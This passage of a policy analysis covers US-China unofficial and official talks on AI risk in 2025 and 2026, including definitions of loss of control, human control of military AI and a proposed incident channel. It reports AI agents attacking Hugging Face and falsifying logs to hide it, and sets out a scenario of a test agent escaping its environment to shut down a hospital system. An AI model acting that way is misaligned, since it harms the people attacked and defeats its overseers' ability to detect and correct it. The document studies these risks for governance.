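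Li also includes "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which he takes from the Chinese framework. If a terrorist persuades a chatbot to help make a pathogen, Americans would usually call that misuse, since the chatbot may be doing what its user asks.

The difference would matter if the governments promised to report incidents or adopt safeguards. China might report many ordinary faults that the United States would not count as incidents. Li's list of measures includes filters that block dangerous requests and answers. These could stop the terrorist, but they would do little about an agent that copies itself. A government could therefore count its filters as work on loss of control without addressing the danger that most concerns the American team. Li also lists regular tests by developers for potential loss of control, which are closer to what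 the Americans have in mind.

The Chinese report goes further than the American glossary by borrowing two tests that courts have used in international law to decide when a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" only if it helps organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions and also finances, trains, equips or supports it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. Li suggests that lawyers could apply both tests to AI by analogy. If a military trained an AI agent for cyberattacks and the agent hit a hospital without an order, the military might have overall control but not effective control. The choice of test could then decide whether the victim's government could hold the other state responsible.

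### Which dangers to address first

*Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a paper by members of both delegations, gives some idea of why sorting risks proved difficult. In it, Sisson considers three ways to decide which military AI crises to address first. The usual method multiplies the probability of an event by the harm it would do. A failure that would kill 10,000 people has an expected toll of 100 deaths if its probability is 1 per cent, but only one death if its probability is 0.01 per cent. Sisson finds no accepted way to estimate such probabilities for military AI.

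Governments could instead count the foreseeable ways each kind of system might cause a crisis, or start with the systems closest to use. Sun Chenghao of CISS, who replied to Sisson in the same paper, preferred to start with technology that is nearly ready while watching for less mature systems that might suddenly advance.

Colin Kahl, in his own reply, saw a more basic obstacle. Inspectors may be unable to tell whether software is civilian or military, or whether a particular drone contains AI at all. Checking thoroughly enough to find out could expose military secrets. Kahl therefore proposed several steps that do not depend on a full inspection:

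- The two militaries would notify each other of exercises with AI-enabled systems, such as drone swarms.
- They would agree on ways to verify messages on crisis channels, so that neither side mistook a deepfake for a real commander.
- A human would have to authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters between their ships or aircraft.
- Neither country would use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command and control.

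The last proposal would add to the Lima statement, which covers who decides to use nuclear weapons but not interference with the systems that carry out the decision.

Sun warned that a claim of human control means little if the human only gives formal approval. He wanted a person "in the loop" or "on the loop" for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations. Someone on the loop supervises and can intervene but need not approve each action, so negotiators would still have to specify which decisions require approval.

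### The digital economy agreement of October 2025

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund met in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former US director of national intelligence, led eight Americans, and Xu Lin, the fund's chairman, led 16 Chinese delegates. Xiao Qian took part in both this dialogue and the Brookings one. Neither delegation included anyone from a leading AI developer. Several delegates worked for investors, an insurer, a technology trade association or semiconductor firms, and some of them could benefit from the looser trade restrictions that the delegations recommended.

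Unlike the Brookings and Tsinghua teams, these delegations published a joint text. Its main recommendations on AI risk are:

- Neither country should conduct cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure.
- The governments should begin talks on AI safety and security, with a focus on compatible testing methods.
- Leading laboratories and safety experts should hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control, free from bilateral pressures.
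- Both countries should promote AI red lines at the United Nations and elsewhere, and invite countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore to discuss extreme risks.

The proposal on testing is realistic because it does not require common standards. If a Chinese laboratory measured how well a model could write malicious software, an American one should be able to understand the result and repeat the test. Each country could still decide for itself what score made a model too dangerous.

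A promise not to attack data centres would matter most if one government feared its rival was about to gain a decisive lead in AI, since it might then consider sabotage. But the delegates did not explain how a victim would identify the attacker, or what should happen if a system in one country's data centre began attacking the other country without human instruction.

The delegates also proposed joint AI research on healthcare, biotechnology and green technology, which they considered less sensitive for national security. Biotechnology fits this description poorly, because the same tools could help people make weapons.

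Both delegations called official contacts on the digital economy "inadequate, inconsistent, and politically constrained" and wrote that Track II was often "the only functioning venue for substantive exchange" on issues that officials were not addressing. The delegates had an interest in saying so, but their complaint was fair on AI risk. The two governments were talking about trade. Trump and Xi met in South Korea while the dialogue was under way and agreed to delay several measures that each had announced.

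The text from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations recommends formal links between Track II talks and any official talks in 2026. The delegates also wanted more technical experts on government delegations, and contacts that would continue after a change of administration.

### Where the two countries' documents overlap

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for topics in published documents rather than in what dialogue participants said. They compared 30 Chinese documents with 14 American ones, using laws, standards, government policies and company papers they collected in April 2024. They left out international declarations and think tank reports because they wanted to know what each country told its own people.

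Researchers read each document line by line in its original language and labelled passages by risk, by method of governance, or by both. They used categories from an existing database of AI policy, with some additions. An editor checked samples of this work. Two authors then separately graded the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled differences by discussion. The researchers did not calculate how often their labels matched, so readers cannot tell how far the results depend on individual judgement.

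The paper found strong overlap on the risks of unreliable systems and of systems that give users too little information about how they work. Overlap was also strong on using AI to improve safety and on consulting a range of interested groups. It was moderate for dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, model testing and outside audits, and weak for privacy and legal liability.

These grades need some caution. Strong overlap may mean only that a subject is uncontroversial, since a government can easily support reliability in general. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, and the American evidence relied heavily on a Biden order that Trump has since rescinded. According to the study, the new administration avoided the word "safety". Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS and so has an interest in finding common ground.

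The table compares some of these grades with the subjects of unofficial talks.

| Subject | Overlap in the documents | Unofficial talks in 2025 and early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Strong | One Brookings-Tsinghua exercise on inconsistent AI behaviour |
| Model testing | Moderate | Compatible methods proposed in the digital economy agreement |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Some common ground, within the moderate grade for dangerous capabilities | Digital economy agreement; IDAIS in London |
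| Biological misuse | Shared concern, within the same moderate grade | 14th Brookings-Tsinghua round; INHR's working group |
| Loss of control | Some Chinese concern, but much more in American documents | 13th and 14th Brookings-Tsinghua rounds; digital economy agreement; IDAIS in Shanghai |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Not a category in the study | AI and nuclear weapons at the 13th and 14th Brookings-Tsinghua rounds |
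| Privacy | Weak | Further discussion recommended in the digital economy agreement |

The unofficial groups spent much of their time on subjects where the documents overlapped only partly. In *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) say they set aside topics likely to be too sensitive. They recommended that Track II explore newer methods of governance and that governments discuss dangerous capabilities and the spread of AI to non-state groups. But the official dialogue was not meeting, so unofficial groups discussed these security questions instead.

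A Chinese list of proposed topics from November 2024 was closer to the later agendas. In *AI*, a commentary for China-US Focus, Sun and Zhang (2024) recommended talks on misuse by non-state actors and on how to control very advanced systems. They also wanted Track II participants to identify agreements and differences before each official meeting and review the results afterwards. Both worked at CISS, which helps to organise the Brookings dialogue, so the similarity is unsurprising.

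The two countries' shared concern about cyberattacks is mainly about criminals and terrorists. American documents warned of AI that could attack computers autonomously, and a Chinese standard mentioned AI-written malware. But the US government also feared that American investment could strengthen the cyber capabilities of rival states, including China. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams avoided some of this conflict by discussing non-state actors. The digital economy delegates addressed it more directly by asking both states to refrain from certain attacks.

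Siddiqui and colleagues found that the two countries tested for different things when it came to biological and chemical weapons. Under American policy, the question was whether a model made it easier to build a weapon than the internet alone did. A Chinese safety benchmark placed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. A model could pass a content test by refusing to name a poison, yet still help someone who split the work into innocent-looking questions, while another might fail for repeating school textbook facts that gave a terrorist no real help.

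Chinese policy on this subject has changed since the researchers collected their documents. They report that a Chinese standard mentioned AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons in early 2024, but a later draft dropped this. The newer Chinese framework quoted in the CISS glossary raises the concern again, warning that terrorists could use AI to design, make and use such weapons.

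## Official talks resume, May to December 2026

Donald Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026 was the first by an American president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced that Xi Jinping would visit Washington in the autumn. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the two leaders had also agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), which gives no date, agenda or list of ministries for the talks.

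Ryan Hass, who worked on an earlier state visit by Xi while in government, expected the promise to have consequences. In a Brookings podcast released on 1 July, he argued that the two leaders knew they would meet again in September and would not have raised expectations about AI unless they meant to show some progress by then.

### The Washington summit

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first exchange took place during trade talks in the United States shortly before the summit, under the two sides' "economic and trade consultation mechanism". AI therefore fell to different officials than in 2024, when diplomats and national security officials led the Geneva delegations. In 2026 China's commerce ministry announced the dialogue, and the most prominent American was Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"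 dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent spent the weekend before the summit working with Chinese officials on a channel for AI incidents.

According to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), Xi told Trump at the White House on 24 September that the two countries should use their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other". The phrase was probably a complaint about American chip controls. Xi also wanted the two countries to continue talking, prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control.

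The White House published a fact sheet on the results late on 25 September. According to Berkowitz, it contains two commitments on AI, under which the governments would hold a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and create a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), has the same two commitments and places the next round in November.

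The White House added that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's announcement uses "AI" throughout. The two terms probably refer to the same technology, since Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

### What Shenzhen produced

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They gave different accounts of their discussion of AI.

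According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and wanted to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". These were Xi's proposals rather than agreed points. The action plan that the two sides agreed to draw up is for their relationship as a whole. The Chinese account doesn't mention military AI or the dialogue and incident channel announced in September.

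Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, describes this as new for a president who had insisted that regulation would slow American innovation. It found no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the governments would negotiate them. Trump also had domestic reasons for the announcement, because growing technical outages in the United States had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

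Bessent described the most specific result, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne, also has him giving two narrower versions, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

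The differences would matter in combat. Suppose a ship's air defence system detects an incoming missile and fires without human approval. This would violate the broad version, unless switching the system on counts as involvement. The narrower versions would not cover it, because shooting down one missile is hardly a major operation. Now suppose a general orders an offensive and lets an AI system choose several hundred targets. This satisfies the last version, because a human launched the operation, but no human has helped choose the targets.

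TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The evidence for the agreement also rests on Bessent's word. As of 20 November, the White House had not issued its own account of the meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. In Lima in 2024, by contrast, both governments published the same words on human control of nuclear weapons. Bessent called the Shenzhen agreement one of the trip's main achievements, so he had a reason to present it favourably.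 Xi's remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it, because Xi may have meant civilian AI.

It is also unclear whether the governments held the round of AI talks they had promised for November. Experts had expected it around the APEC summit, but neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor the reports of Trump's and Bessent's remarks mention it. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

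Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. In Geneva in 2024, discussion of export controls had displaced discussion of safety. This time Xi still called for more coordination on safety, although he gives up little by doing so while the content of the talks remains so vague.

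### Unofficial meetings between the summits

Unofficial groups also offered the governments advice during these months. In June, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026) drew on 14 rounds of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue to suggest where the two countries could cooperate. Tsinghua CISS published the collection, so it presents the Chinese side of the dialogue, and several of its arguments are close to Beijing's official positions.

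In her essay, written before the Beijing summit, Xiao Qian proposed that the two countries strengthen communication about major AI incidents, discuss safety testing, and explore confidence-building measures for military AI and cyber operations. Of these three proposals, the Washington agreement included only the first.

Sun Chenghao proposed two ways to broaden the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. China and the United States could persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, or they could extend it to "other strategic systems with high deterrence potential". Sun did not name these systems and suggested that Track II participants begin by defining them. Long-range conventional missiles and cyberweapons that can shut down a power grid would be obvious candidates, but including them would be difficult because militaries use such weapons more readily than nuclear ones and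 would give up more by slowing them down.

He also wanted to make the nuclear principle more precise. Experts would divide nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, from deployment to the final decision, and identify what AI could get wrong at each.

In his essay on military AI, Qi Haotian explains why such errors are hard to separate from human decisions. He divides the technology's effects into three levels. At the tactical level, AI shortens the time between detecting a target and firing at it, and mistakes usually have limited effects, though they can spread. At the level of a theatre of war, it combines information from many sources and advises commanders, but the battle may move faster than they can control. At the strategic level, better AI reconnaissance could help one country find the nuclear forces the other would use to retaliate. A government that expects to lose those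 forces may want to use them first.

Qi argues that whether a machine controls the button is only part of the main strategic problem, because militaries embed AI at many points in "complex human-machine loops". In a crisis, for instance, one program might select satellite images, another might estimate whether the enemy has moved its missiles, and a third might draft options for the president. The president would make the final decision, as the Lima statement requires, but would depend on software at every earlier stage. Neither the Lima statement nor Bessent's formula addresses that dependence.

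Qi proposes that the two countries strengthen nuclear stability by promising not to use nuclear weapons first. China has long advocated this policy and the United States has not adopted it, so the proposal is unlikely to appeal to American negotiators. His account of the arms race is less partisan. He writes that each country wants to use AI to shift the military balance in its own favour, not merely to protect what it has. Reassurance may therefore not be enough to slow them down.

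The collection also shows why Washington's name for the official talks might puzzle Chinese officials. Lu Chuanying writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, let alone anything more advanced.

At about the same time, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams presented their work to other governments. R. David Edelman and Xiao Qian appeared together at the UN's Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics in Geneva. Edelman said on the Brookings podcast that people there worried about where the US-China relationship was heading and wanted any bilateral talks to fit into a global dialogue. Some wanted an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He doubted that a single body could manage the task, because international organisations may be even slower than governments and often exclude the companies that build AI.

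On the same podcast, Hass advised the governments to agree on an agenda before their delegations met. He thought AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure were the most pressing subject. Edelman said Chinese contacts were also worried about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, but he considered this a "pretty tall order" for Trump and Xi to discuss. The September agreement matches Hass's advice in one respect, since Bessent prepared the incident channel before the presidents met, though any experienced negotiator would have done the same.

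Samm Sacks told NPR that other private meetings took place over the summer. In August the Asia Society and the Chinese Communist Party's International Department held their Track 1.5 session in Beijing, which covered AI among other subjects. The session gave Americans direct access to Chinese officials a month before Xi travelled to Washington. Public summaries of the session do not link it to the incident channel.

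### How an incident channel would work

A hotline only carries messages, so the governments must also decide which events require a message, who sends it and what it contains. Berkowitz reported that after the Washington summit it remained unclear which events would require a message and what it would contain.

American analysts interviewed by VOA proposed different triggers for an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected alerts when an autonomous AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce many more alerts than Chan's, including some about harmless intrusions. Under Chan's, officials might spend the first hours of an incident arguing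 about how serious it was.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. She added that the two leaders should hear quickly of any incident that affected nuclear command and control.

The events of 2026 made such incidents easier to imagine. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models took part in the July attack on Hugging Face and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. Both cases affected OpenAI's own country or an ally. If the same accident had happened in China, the Chinese government would have had much less reason to accept an innocent explanation.

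Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's ability to find weaknesses in software. The agent escapes from its test environment, enters the network of a hospital in the Chinese city of Chengdu and shuts down the system that stores patients' records. Nobody at the company or in the American government ordered this.

The company first has to notice its agent's attack, which could take days, particularly if the agent has altered the logs. The Hugging Face attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI established only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report. In the Chengdu case, Chinese investigators might trace the attack to an American data centre long before the company knew it was responsible.

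The company then has to tell its government. Triolo said both countries would need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such a requirement, company lawyers might advise waiting until an investigation was complete. He also thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. They would check the company's report against an agreed threshold and alert their counterparts in Beijing.

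An early alert would be more believable than a late one. A country that had attacked deliberately would normally want its target to remain unaware, and it would lose that secrecy by warning China before the hospital noticed. Once Beijing had complained, a guilty government would send the same message as an innocent one. Even an early warning would not be proof, because an intelligence agency that expected to be discovered could invent a runaway agent as an excuse.

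Each additional detail would make the alert more useful in Beijing but could also give something away.

| What the American alert contains | How it helps China | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Times and internet addresses | Technicians can find the agent's traffic and block it | Part of the company's network |
| A statement that nobody ordered the attack | Officials have a reason to delay retaliation | An American company has lost control of an agent |
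| The software flaw the agent used | Other hospitals can repair it | A way to attack any hospital with the same software, including American ones |
| What the model can do by itself | Defenders know what else to look for | The abilities of a model that may be secret |
| The agent's complete logs | Investigators can check the American explanation | How the company tests and controls its agents |

The first two items would be enough for an initial alert. Technical staff could negotiate over the others once they had stopped the agent. China's reply would also confirm which systems the agent had damaged and reveal how much Chinese monitoring had detected. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that whether it lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

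Companies cannot report every incident. If an unknown person downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American hospital, the developer may know nothing about it, and Beijing could only reply that it was not responsible. Bessent has alleged that "dangerous" Chinese models played a part in cyberattacks, and a channel limited to accidents would do little to settle such accusations. The governments would have to decide whether the channel also covers deliberate attacks by people neither of them controls.

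IAPS has proposed an arrangement modelled on the US-China maritime safety talks. Under a 1998 agreement, military officers from the two countries meet to discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. Unlike a hotline, these talks take place regularly, usually well after the event, and allow specialists to look for patterns. In an AI version, technical staff could meet a few months after the Chengdu intrusion. They could compare what each side knew at the time, discuss smaller incidents that never reached the hotline and shorten the next alert.

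With regular meetings, the people who use the channel would also already know each other. But the meetings would not guarantee an answer in a crisis, as the failed American call of 2023 showed, and Beijing cancelled the maritime meetings when it suspended military talks in 2022. The maritime comparison is also limited by differences in technical evidence. Both crews see a near-collision between ships and can record it on radar, but after an AI intrusion, the most important evidence may be on one company's servers, and the agent may have changed it.

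### Official subjects and earlier proposals

Participants in the unofficial talks had raised all the main subjects of the official agenda before 2026. The table compares four of these subjects. Earlier proposals may exist, because most of the meetings were private.

| Subject | Official position by late November 2026 | Early unofficial statement | Evidence of a link | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
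| Incident alerts | Channel agreed in September, with no published trigger | April 2024: Brookings suggests agreeing on a channel for deepfakes that spread from one country to the other | Xiao asked for communication about major AI incidents shortly before the May summit; no known official acknowledgement | Intrusions by AI agents; existing military crisis lines |
| Testing before release | Not in Xinhua's announcement of the September agreement; "joint guardrails" might include it | October 2023: IDAIS scientists ask for independent audits of leading developers | None known | Mythos and other models that can find software flaws |
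| Human judgement | Xi calls for human control of AI; Bessent reports agreement on military decisions | December 2020: Fu and Allen report support for "appropriate human oversight or control" of weapons | Sun proposed extending the nuclear principle in June 2026; no known official acknowledgement | The Lima statement; each government's existing policy |
| Non-state actors | Xi calls for joint work against "misuse and abuse" but does not name such groups | April 2024: CISS reports agreement to watch for misuse by hackers or terrorists | Edelman heard the concern from Chinese contacts; no known path to the presidents | More capable models; both governments' fear of terrorism and crime |

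The case for unofficial influence is strongest for incident alerts, because Xiao's proposal came before the official channel and closely resembles it. But the foreign ministry's announcement in May mentioned only a dialogue, and the channel became part of the public agreement in September, after the Hugging Face attack. This order suggests that the accidents made a channel urgent. The experts' proposals could still have helped officials see what it might look like. Nobody who negotiated the channel has said where the idea came from.

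Testing before release has the weakest place on the official agenda. Scientists and scholars had asked for it repeatedly, most recently at the IDAIS meeting in London in April 2026. A government might adopt the idea without their urging, because a model that can hack into hospitals' computers gives it a reason to test later models. But testing rules would directly restrict American companies. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", so a joint rule with China would be difficult for him to accept.

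The match on human judgement is inexact, since Sun wanted to extend human control to particular strategic weapons, while Bessent spoke of military decisions in general. Qi's essay points to a closer source for the American position, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which already requires that systems let commanders use "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force. Bessent may have been describing an existing American policy that Xi was willing to accept in conversation.

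The concern about non-state actors is so common that its origin is almost impossible to trace. Long before anyone held a dialogue on AI, governments feared that terrorists would obtain dangerous technology. Unofficial talks may still have shown each side that the other shared the concern, which is useful to negotiators.

### Why military AI is less visible

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue initially focused on weapons, and its participants have proposed rules on targets, data, drone exercises and interference with nuclear command. None of these rules appears in public accounts of the Washington agreement. In November, Bessent described the first military result of the official talks, which no government had published.

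Part of the reason is probably that trade negotiators held the first AI dialogue of 2026. They can discuss companies, cyberattacks and economic damage, but they do not write rules for commanders or know which weapons their militaries are testing. If defence officials discussed AI elsewhere that year, neither government publicised it.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Scholars can invent a weapon with no named owner for an exercise, but a serving officer who discusses how a real weapon fails may help an enemy defeat it. Sun favours extending the nuclear principle but advises the governments to build on points they already accept instead of "rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". Xiao and Zhu predicted in 2024 that officials would prefer civilian subjects for the same reason.

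American advisers have low expectations too. A Brookings commentary rejects Triolo's idea of a "crisis management mechanism", with red lines on several subjects including "autonomous military escalation", as too ambitious for the next phase. It recommends regular contact between technical experts in government agencies, without bargaining over concessions. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the Washington summit might already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argued in VOA that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, and so has little reason to accept limits.

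Human control also has a disadvantage in military AI that it doesn't have in civilian AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. Qi describes the same ambition in both countries. A commander who must review each recommendation loses some of that speed, and will worry that the enemy is not reviewing its own. Neither government could easily check, because an outside observer can see a missile launch but not how long an officer considered it.

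Liao thinks governments still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, widen or prolong a war, and that they should "do this homework before paying a terrible price". The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have written such scenarios since their early meetings, but have published little about what happened when participants played them out.
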